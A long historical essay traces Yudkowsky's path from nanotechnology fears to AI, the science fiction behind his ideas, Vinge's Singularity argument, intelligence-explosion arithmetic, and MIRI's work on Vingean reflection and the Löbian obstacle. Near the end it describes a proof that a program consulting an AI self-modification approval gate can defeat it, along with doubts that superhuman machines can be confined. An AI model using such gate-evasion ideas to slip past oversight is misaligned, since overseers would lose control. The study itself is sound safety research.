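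In November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote to a stranger about the "materialist Utopia aspect" of nanotechnology and told him that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful. By the end of August 1997, he had seen that the whole human species might die. This ought to have made him re-examine his plans, which already involved hurrying to build AI. Instead, as he says in *Raised in Technophilia*, he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" for a new reason, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

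His posts from the time support this. In December 1998 Billy Brown, a member of the list who thought a self-improving AI extremely dangerous, asked why anybody should build one. "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that trying to slow nanotechnology down would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American company. In January 1999 he dismissed "active shields", the defences that some supporters of nanotechnology hoped for, as "a pipe dream".

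That March another member, den Otter (1999), quoted Yudkowsky's forecast that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance. Yudkowsky thought a war fought with nanotechnology would realistically come before 2015 and superintelligent AI in 2020. On those dates, the war would come first unless somebody sped up the development of AI.

Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 and revised it in 2000. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he argued. He set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI, and preferably 2005, and called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to help fund the work. Fear of extinction was therefore one of the reasons for founding the institute, but the danger he feared at that stage was nanotechnology. His reasoning was close to Moravec's argument for haste in *Mind Children*. Racing to build AI first only makes sense if AI is safer than nanotechnology,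 which Yudkowsky took for granted because he still believed that a superintelligence would be moral.

Yudkowsky's view of nanotechnology may have softened slightly by the time the institute was founded. On 12 July 2000, fifteen days earlier, he wrote that nanomaterials would probably start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and enter the economy gradually. This is closer to Feynman's view, but Yudkowsky was writing about manufacturing, and an army might pay more for a weapon than a factory would pay for materials.

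### The main character does not die halfway

The books contained warnings. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, Pournelle had "quite a bit" to say about how the rules change once people leave the Earth, and how someone who is careless just once in sealing a pressure suit will die. Yudkowsky thinks he ignored the warnings because in the novels such deaths happened to other people, and the main character didn't usually die halfway through.

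He did not think he was immortal, and was reluctant even to learn to drive, but he treated the future of humanity as the main character: "Lives could be lost, but not the Future." He says that his own hope and optimism determined which parts of the lesson he absorbed, and he asks readers not to blame Pournelle, his father or science fiction in general.

If he is right, a story can mislead someone even if nothing in it is false. Each fatal accident in a space novel may be realistic, but a reader who has finished a few hundred novels has seen almost every hero survive. The idea is persuasive, but nobody can now check it. Yudkowsky wrote it a decade after the nanotechnology debate, when he was looking for errors of this type. In the introduction to *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, his editors later presented the series it belongs to as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief".

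His refusal to blame the books is better supported, because other people read the same ones and reacted differently. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, an essay from 2000, another enthusiast remembers reading *Engines of Creation* and being depressed for many months about grey goo, which seemed worse than nuclear war. Drexler's warnings were plain enough to that reader. Sullivan's case supports the same conclusion.

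Yudkowsky also concluded that a little rationality is not enough. In 1998 he knew that hypotheses had to be testable and that he must not rationalise, and he considered himself far above average at following these rules. Yet when he spotted his mistake about extinction, he accused himself of having been too attached to the technology, and then found reasons to keep the plan. He wanted a much more demanding discipline, of the kind he had already read about in stories.

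### "Gulf" and *The World of Null-A*

Raymond (2021), in *Rationalism before the Sequences*, says that American science fiction between 1940 and 1960 had a strong line of stories in which ordinary human beings become more intelligent by training. He leaves out stories about mind uploading, since no reader could act on them. Eric Raymond is a programmer about twenty years older than Yudkowsky, and his essay describes what it was like to look for such a discipline before the internet. The Sequences are the blog posts on reasoning that Yudkowsky began in 2006.

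His main example is Heinlein's "Gulf" (1949). A spy who is trying to stop an evil conspiracy stumbles on a benign one, whose members call themselves *Homo novis*, or new man. They have developed techniques for thinking clearly even when they are tired, hungry or under fire, and an invented language that makes thought faster and more precise. They recruit the spy and teach him the language. They also secretly test his character by seeing whether he can cooperate in gentling a horse. At the end the spy, one of Yudkowsky's heroes, dies saving the world.

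In A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, a giant machine on a future Earth tests people's reasoning for a month to decide who will get the best jobs and who may live on Venus, where everybody is so well trained that they need no government. Gilbert Gosseyn arrives to take the tests and finds out that his memories are false. He is shot dead, wakes in a second body, and gets caught up in a plot to conquer the solar system. *Astounding* serialised the story in 1945, a year before the date Raymond gives. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, van Vogt confirmed that the hero's name is a pun on "go sane".

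Both writers drew on General Semantics, a system for clearer thinking that Alfred Korzybski set out in the 1930s. Korzybski taught that people confuse words with the things they stand for. A map is not the territory, and two things with the same name are still different things. "Null-A" means non-Aristotelian, because Korzybski wanted people to give up Aristotle's black-and-white logic. Van Vogt took liberties with the system. His hero's chief technique is a pause in which the rational part of the brain takes control of the emotional part, but Korzybski never mentions this technique, according to Fancyclopedia 3, an encyclopedia of science fiction fandom. The critic Ted Gioia, in *The World of Null-A by A.E. van Vogt*, says he has rarely read a story with so little going on intellectually.

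In *Rationalist Fiction*, a post from 2009, Yudkowsky compares Gosseyn, the hero of van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, with Sherlock Holmes, whom he considers useless as a model because Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic. Gosseyn has learned methods that other people in his society also use. Van Vogt describes some of them and shows Gosseyn using them at the moment of decision instead of explaining everything afterwards. The comparison is a little generous, since van Vogt also gives Gosseyn an extra brain with powers that no training could produce, but readers can still use the methods he learned.

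Yudkowsky could think of only one other novel that met all three conditions, Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*. He gave partial credit to the first of Asimov's Foundation novels because the reader follows the politician Salvor Hardin as he reasons through a crisis. He did not mention "Gulf", which is consistent with Raymond's report that Yudkowsky acknowledged its influence but found *Null-A* more exciting.

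Stiegler's novels also show how hard it can be to separate fiction from research. Yudkowsky says that Stiegler was inspired by Drexler and Hanson, among others. Yudkowsky also says he first heard of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, from another Stiegler novel, *Earthweb*. Stiegler had not invented these markets, and Hanson was one of their main advocates.

### From van Vogt to the Sequences

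Yudkowsky first read the sentence "The map is not the territory" in *Null-A*. He also says the novels affected him in ways he did not realise until years later. That influence is hard to assess, but the sentence is easy to trace in his later work. In "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006), he wrote of carrying one's map through to reflecting the territory. When the institute published the Sequences as a book in 2015, it titled the first part "Map and Territory".

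Raymond immediately recognised the phrase in "Twelve Virtues" and calls it an obviously intentional reference to General Semantics, which he says "rocked" Yudkowsky's world as it had his own. But Yudkowsky mentions in *Rationalist Fiction* that he had only just looked up the phrase and discovered that Korzybski invented it. By then he had been using it for at least three years. He must have known that it had something to do with General Semantics, the subject of the novel, but he was echoing van Vogt rather than Korzybski.

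Raymond's list of sources also supports this. He asked Yudkowsky by email about his reading, and starred each work Yudkowsky said he had read. Eighteen of the 26 works have a star, including all six works of science fiction: *Null-A*, "Gulf", *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, *David's Sling*, David Zindell's *Neverness* and Walter Jon Williams's *Aristoi*. Of the four non-fiction books on General Semantics, which include Korzybski's own *Science and Sanity*, only S. I. Hayakawa's popular *Language in Thought and Action* has a star. In *Eric S. Raymond—Me and Less Wrong*, an online discussion of an earlier piece by Raymond, a commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying that he had given up on Korzybski and read Hayakawa instead.

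The stars are good evidence of what Yudkowsky had read, because he supplied the information, but they do not show when he read it or what he thought of it. Raymond also chose works about training the mind, and he may have included some of the novels because Yudkowsky had mentioned them. Raymond says that an essay on "where Eliezer got his ideas" would be "stupidly reductive". He wanted to show that several people of that generation were searching for the same thing and finding the same few books. Reading "Gulf" in about 1971 changed the direction of his own life, so he had a personal reason to notice the similarity.

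People dispute how much of the Sequences goes back to General Semantics. One participant in the discussion of Raymond had read *Science and Sanity* at about fifteen because Heinlein's stories mentioned it, and now recommended the Sequences as a modern substitute. He said both separate words from things and insist that a physical object always has more to it than any description. Another participant, relying on the sceptic Martin Gardner, suspected that the good parts of General Semantics all came from earlier work. If so, Yudkowsky could have found them almost anywhere, which would weaken any argument from general resemblance but not the evidence of the borrowed sentence.

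Yudkowsky took the technical ideas at the core of the Sequences from statisticians and psychologists. He says that in 1998 he had "no Bayes or Kahneman at all", meaning the theory of how to revise a belief in proportion to the evidence and the experimental study of errors in judgement. Van Vogt gave him a memorable phrase and an example of someone using a method. Raymond draws a similar distinction, saying that non-fiction provided the materials and science fiction the desire to put them together.

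### *Homo novis* and the twenty sane people

Yudkowsky rejected one part of Heinlein's story. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he says that as a teenager he disliked the "Randian and Nietzschean" tendency in science fiction to admire superior individuals who owe nothing to anyone else. He had read enough of it to see the trap, and he writes of his younger self, "No screeds on Homo novis for him." He refused to set himself apart from other people. He thought everyone, including himself, needed more intelligence, and he wrote that the strong could only do their duty to the weak by making them equally strong.

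His September 1998 post *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* supports this flattering memory. In it he divides thinkers into rocks, mortals and the beings that would exist after the Singularity, and calls it silly to sort the mortals by intelligence. This modesty is unusual because it depends on the expected superintelligence being so far above everyone that differences between humans no longer matter.

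Yudkowsky was less modest about sanity. When someone asked him in January 1999 how many people he considered relatively sane, he answered that there were almost certainly no more than twenty. He named himself, the person who had asked, the novelist Greg Egan and four others, and added some possible cases, including Socrates and Walter Jon Williams, the author of *Aristoi*. He described sanity as "a highly specialized mental discipline", comparable to Zen meditation. He had refused to rank people by the intelligence they were born with, but he was willing to rank them by training. Raymond says the new men of "Gulf" also set themselves apart by training.

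## Vernor Vinge's early stories and his 1993 essay on the Singularity

Yudkowsky joked that Vinge's 1987 collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*, would turn readers into fanatics. The passage that mattered most to Yudkowsky comes from a note in which Vinge explains why he never wrote the sequel to one of the stories. Vinge says there that an author cannot work out what a much cleverer mind would do. This difficulty later became part of a forecast, and eventually a problem in mathematical logic that the institute's researchers tried to solve.

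### "Bookworm, Run!" and the missing sequel

The hero of "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* magazine published in 1966, is a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. Scientists have used a computer to raise his intelligence to a human level, but all he wants is to read, as Olson notes in *Singularity*, a review of Vinge's career.

Vinge could write the chimpanzee because it ends up about as clever as a person. He thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The wiki page *Vinge law* reproduces Vinge's account. Vinge advised other writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them when they are children, senile or in disguise.

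Vinge had extrapolated a technology straightforwardly and arrived at something he could not describe. He concluded that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first tried to present the idea in print in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

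Yudkowsky later summarized the literary half of this as "Vinge's Law": characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author can cheat a little by planting the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, choosing only puzzles the character can solve, or declaring that a plan which merely sounds clever will work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes the character look faster than the author, but not capable of thoughts the author could never have.

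Vinge's Law applies equally to a story set next year and one set a million years from now, so it gives no reason to think that superhuman minds are coming. To argue that they were, Vinge needed separate evidence about technology, which he did not set out in full until 1993.

### *True Names* and *Marooned in Realtime*

Around 1978, Vinge was using his university's computer from home when a stranger began typing messages to him. They chatted for a while, each trying to find out who the other was, until Vinge said he was really a personality simulator and broke the connection. He told the editor Kevin Kelly in a *Wired* interview around 1995 that he then thought he had just lived through a science fiction story (Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*).

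The story became *True Names* (1981). Its hackers meet in a computer network that they perceive as a fantasy landscape, and they hide their real names because anyone who learns a hacker's name can control him. The government catches one of them, Roger Pollack, and forces him to investigate the Mailman, a member of the group who answers messages only after long delays. To fight the Mailman, Pollack and an ally take over so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become more than human. The Mailman turns out to be a program that a government researcher had left running. It answered slowly because it needed a long time to imitate a person.

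Vinge avoids Campbell's objection in two ways in this story. The artificial mind appears in disguise and thinks slowly, and the amplified humans lose their powers before the reader has to follow many of their thoughts.

The superhumans never appear in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). People have travelled into the future inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still, and come out to find that everybody else disappeared some time in the twenty-third century. The few who remain gather on an empty Earth fifty million years later and argue about whether aliens or a war destroyed humanity, or whether it became something they would not recognise. Vinge never settles the question. He told Strange Horizons, an online magazine, that in hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, a reader can often see what the author has introduced to keep the background intelligible.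 The bobbles keep this story intelligible by carrying ordinary people past the event that Vinge could not describe.

### The 1993 essay

In March 1993 Vinge presented the argument as nonfiction at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Developers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended on better computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades.

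Vinge expected smarter-than-human minds to start a runaway process like Good's intelligence explosion. He compared it with the appearance of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did the same at much higher speeds might leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals.

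Vinge quoted Good at length but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

### The forecast and its dates

Vinge believed that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. About two years later he told Kelly that, if his ideas were right, it would happen within fifty years, or by about 2045.

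Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without the kind of superhuman mind he meant. His wider range is still open, and recent evidence makes it look reasonable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

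The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in the same month, November 2026. The *Update* reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive probably in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. That would fall within Vinge's range, more than two years before it ends.

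METR's result is weaker evidence for this than the forecast is, because a model that completes half of METR's long software tasks is not yet a mind beyond human understanding. Vinge had also given himself a twenty-five-year range. Even so, his prediction was much better than that of Good, who in 1965 thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

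### Did the writers feel it first?

Vinge wrote that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel concrete effects of the coming Singularity. As they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do, they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now put it in the near future. Even an empire covering a few planets seemed to belong to a post-human future.

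Vinge's evidence for this was mostly his own experience. He cited a novel by Olaf Stapledon to show where writers used to put such things, but he named no writer who had run into the wall. He also recalled that when he began writing, his ideas took decades to enter the general culture. By 1993 they seemed to take eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. In the *Strange Horizons* interview he said that people who think about technical progress mostly reach the idea independently. If so, writers had no special access to it, although their trade may have brought them to the problem sooner, because novelists, unlike engineers making forecasts, have to say what happens after a superhuman mind appears.

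Nine of the thirty entries in the 1993 essay's bibliography are stories or novels. Vinge cited four works for the statement that people became more aware of the coming change between the 1960s and the 1980s. Two were his own, "Bookworm, Run!" and the *Omni* piece, and the others were a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén and Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which the world changes within hours. He used Frank Herbert's *Dune* as an example of a society that has banned thinking machines, and *True Names* for the possibility of an artificial person who is slow because it runs on weak hardware.

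*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly shorter text from the same year, has twelve numbered references, all to non-fiction. It lists the stories separately, among unnumbered other sources, and omits the sentences about "Blood Music" and the ban on thinking machines. The argument is the same, which suggests that it never depended on the fiction. But a historian who had only the numbered references would not learn that Vinge had been thinking about stories.

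### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge considered that the Singularity might not happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds, but Vinge took more interest in a dispute about hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people had assumed, which could leave existing computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. People would have some very powerful computers and a golden age, but progress would end.

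Vinge did not think governments could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large military, economic or even artistic advantage that banning one would only ensure that somebody else made it first. He also doubted that anybody could make a superhuman machine safe by confining it.

Vinge therefore looked for a gentler route, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought improving people with computers should be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, improving connections between nerves and electronics, and treating the internet as a tool that combined human and machine thought. He had hoped to find a clearly safer path but decided he had found only more options. People evolved over millions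 of years to treat competition as deadly, so he thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

This resembles the young Yudkowsky's hopes for AI, but Vinge offered it only as a possibility. He also listed human extinction among the possible results and thought something worse might happen. Anyone who read the essay as a promise that superintelligence would be moral must already have believed that it would be.

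### Page 47 of a library book

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list how he had come across the idea of the Singularity about two years earlier. He had borrowed a copy of *True Names* from the library and read Vinge's sentence about "a kind of singularity" in the second paragraph of page 47. His first thought was that Vinge was right. His next, he recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), was that he had found his life's work. Within months he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" and, in his words, "got large chunks of it wrong".

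Yudkowsky's account is unusually good evidence of influence because he gave the page and paragraph while the event was still recent, and he quickly wrote something new as a result. But the passage is a novelist's comment on the limits of novels. Yudkowsky may also have taken something from the stories in the same volume, though he did not credit them with changing his mind.

Yudkowsky's later account in *My Childhood Death Spiral* agrees on the main point. He knew at once what he would do with his life, but he denies that it was a thunderbolt. He says it was "massively obvious in retrospect" that smarter minds would change the future more than new materials could, and he came to see nanotechnology, his previous plan, as something that intelligence would produce. The memoir now calls what he encountered in 1996 the "intelligence explosion", Good's term, but the original 2008 post had "the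 Singularity", so the present wording is no evidence of what he found in Vinge. In the sentence on page 47, Vinge says only that prediction fails once minds greater than human ones exist. He doesn't mention machines that design better machines, an idea Yudkowsky may have found elsewhere or worked out for himself.

The 1998 post also qualifies his later claim to have assumed until 2000 that AI could not be dangerous. When he first read Vinge, he was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, and took this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He wrote that he could accept the death of the human race if it gave birth to something greater. He had therefore seen that AI might kill everyone, but had not yet accepted that a superintelligence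 might be wrong to do so.

### Four years to infinity

In December 1996 Yudkowsky quoted to the list a definition from his "Staring into the Singularity": smartness is the measure of what a mind sees as obvious, can see as obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. Nobody could put such a quantity into an equation, and he used the speed of computers instead for his worked example.

Yudkowsky had given the calculation to the list in November. Computing power doubles every two years. If the researchers who design computers are themselves running on computers, it should double every two years as they experience time. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the two years' work after that in six months:

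2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4

The series has infinitely many terms, but each term is half of the time that remains, so the total cannot exceed four years. After *n* doublings, the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years are left.

| Doublings | Speed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours |
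| 20 | About 1 million | 2 minutes |

After four years the speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky remarked that mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The word, which Vinge had used for the failure of prediction, therefore had a literal meaning in this calculation.

The result assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If engineers find the easy improvements first, each doubling may need *r* times as much work as the one before, and the doublings then take 2, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)² years and so on. The total is four years if *r* is 1, as the original sum assumes, but eight years if *r* is 1.5. If *r* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and computing power goes on doubling every two years, as it did with human researchers. If *r* is greater than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last even though the researchers keep getting faster.

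It also leaves out the time needed for anything except thinking. If building factories and waiting for experiments take up a tenth of the original two years, and this part does not get faster, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. Computing power would still grow very fast, but it would never become infinite.

Other members of the list objected within days. Hanson replied on 17 November that computing power was not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Vinge had made a similar distinction in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Eugene Leitl, a programmer, answered the next day and disputed Yudkowsky's starting point, saying that the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising and that chip-makers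 would soon reach the limits of their methods. In December a correspondent called Twirlip suggested that the curve might level off at some point.

One version of the essay used estimates of the speed of the brain and of existing computers to calculate a date of 2021 for the Singularity, and Yudkowsky added that he would like to do it sooner. By September 1998 he no longer defended the calculation as a forecast. He told the list that it illustrated positive feedback, and that he could not justify either the endless doubling or the assumption that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. But he thought these faults made it too cautious, because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were better as well as faster. Given hardware as powerful as the brain and a "Manhattan Project", he believed that he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within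 five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky later looked for evidence about the quantity assumed in the sum. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he asked what would happen if engineers at the chip-maker Intel could use only computers from 1998. He could not say how much they would slow down, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall to its 1998 level. Faster computers help people design faster computers, but people still do much of the thinking, and their brains do not improve with each new chip.

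In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the institute, Yudkowsky (2013) repeated the calculation with a doubling time of eighteen months and got 36 months. He called the calculation naive, but thought it hinted that research should speed up substantially if researchers could use their results to make themselves think faster, even if the curve never came near infinity. He estimated that thought could in principle run at least a million times faster than it does in the brain, so physical limits would not prevent this speedup for a long time. At that speed, the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death would pass in about 21 hours.

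He argued that the important question was how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that result from each neutron. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrive after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

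Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in these terms, while warning that minds need not behave like uranium:

- **Fizzle.** If *k* is less than 1, each improvement costs so much more than the last that self-improvement soon stops. Even a machine as clever as von Neumann achieves less than he did, because scientists have already made the easy discoveries.
- **Combustion.** If *k* is slightly above 1, AI adds gradually to the work of the whole economy. Hanson expected something like this, with the world economy doubling every month to every year.
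- **Explosion.** If *k* is well above 1, one system improves its own programs, obtains more hardware and leaves everybody else behind, perhaps before anyone has built another chip factory.

Past evidence does not clearly favour one of these. Human evolution suggests large returns, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Science gives less support for large returns. The number of papers grows exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law covered all these cases, and that people should model the causes of each instead of picking a favourite curve.

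Hanson distrusted such models because they relied on quantities that nobody could measure. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier changes in the rate of economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky answered that those trends all came from human brains of roughly constant design, so they might not continue if the brains changed. He had once asked Kurzweil why a graph of computer speeds should continue smoothly past the point where machines were a billion times as powerful as a person. Kurzweil suggested that the work might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it. This amounts to setting *r* at 2, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

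Whether progress in computer chess looks like an intelligence explosion or a fizzle depends on how it is measured. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, used chess in a blog post against the intelligence explosion. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with 100 points more than an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time. For more than thirty years the best programs gained points at a steady rate, although both the hardware and the algorithms improved exponentially. But each 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chess results don't show which of these measures corresponds to power in the real world.

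Better evidence appeared in November 2026, though outsiders can see only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

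These findings count against a fizzle, at least so far. They do not distinguish combustion from the early stages of an explosion, because research would speed up in both. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### Trusting a stronger player

Vinge told Kelly that things were "completely unknowable" after the Singularity. Judging by chess, this seems too strong. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky gives IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a rating of about 2,700 and the later program Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3,202. The stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference between the two ratings, so a difference of 502 points gives about 0.95. Somebody who barely knows the rules can therefore predict that Rybka would take about 95 per cent of the points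 in a long match against Deep Blue, even if they can't predict any of the moves.

A player weaker than the chess program Rybka cannot always know where it will move, because he could then play those moves himself and be as strong as Rybka. Yudkowsky calls this Vinge's Principle. People cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but they may be able to predict that it will achieve its goals. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky adds that Deep Blue's programmers were in this position when they decided to run it. They did not know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

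The programmers also knew what winning meant, because the rules of chess define it. If people know only that an unfamiliar superintelligence is very capable, they can conclude that it will probably get what it wants, but they also need to know what it wants. The principle became a problem for the institute because an AI that improves itself must decide whether to create a successor more intelligent than itself. It cannot check everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. Vinge faced the same problem when he tried to write his sequel, but a mistake by the AI might affect everybody.

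Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, made reasoning about smarter successors one of the topics of the institute's research agenda. Engineers might verify that a military drone follows its rules of engagement, they wrote, but an artificial general has to run a whole war and must be free to invent strategies that nobody expected. In January 2015 the institute published a full report on the topic by the same two researchers. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they called reasoning reliably about successors far more intelligent than the reasoner "Vingean reflection." The usual theory of rational choice does not help, because it assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including what its successor would do.

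They turned to agents that act only on formal proof. Suppose such an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will serve its own goal, and the successor also acts only on what it can prove. The agent does not need to know what these actions will be if it can prove in general that anything the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, the agent must then prove that its own system is reliable.

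A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. It states that if a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires. The institute called this the Löbian obstacle.

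Agents that trust their future selves without proof have a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. An agent might have to press a button at some time but not care when. It reasons that its future self will press the button, so it doesn't need to press it now. Its future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses it. By 2019, researchers had results only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

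MIRI conceded that real AI systems were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs but defended the approach as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles reappear when agents use probabilities. This is a reasonable defence of studying the problem, but it leaves open whether the obstacles would affect a machine that trusts its successor for the reasons people trust a colleague, such as a good record.

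Researchers outside the institute have since proved a related result. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate that must approve or reject every change an AI proposes to itself. It proves that no gate which always reaches a decision can approve all real improvements and nothing else. The proof uses a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

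Vinge could not predict his superman because the superman was cleverer than he was, but the program that defeats the gate does not have to be intelligent. A few lines of code are enough, because they can consult the gate before acting. A gate can still avoid every harmful change if it also rejects some good ones, as an agent that requires proof does. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can work perfectly if it judges each change by a limited test, such as how the changed program performs within a fixed number of steps. But they construct a series of changes in which the test score rises every time while the AI's true performance gets steadily worse.

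## The Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, where writers and researchers argued

Yudkowsky read Vinge's note alone, and within months he was defending it on the Extropians list, among people who had read many of the same books. Novelists and researchers both posted there, and they argued about the Singularity so often that some members came to treat it as a fact, regardless of who had first thought of it.

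### The list and its missing years

The Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More founded with another graduate student, ran the list. Its early magazine, which the transhumanist Deku-shrub has pieced together from old issues, was subtitled "Vaccine For Future Shock". More's own hopes strongly resembled science fiction. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, he told *Wired* in 1994 that he had always dreamed of a world where people had X-ray vision, carried disintegrator guns and walked through walls. Besides Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky, the members included Drexler, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai.

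The list was private for its first five years. Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that members needed a writer's permission to forward a message, so a public archive would have meant asking many people. In August 1996, More wrote that no archive existed for those years and that a public one had begun a couple of weeks earlier. In June 1999, Yudkowsky took this to mean that the early messages were gone, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, because he had kept practically all of them. Presumably More had meant in 1996 that there was no archive that others could read.

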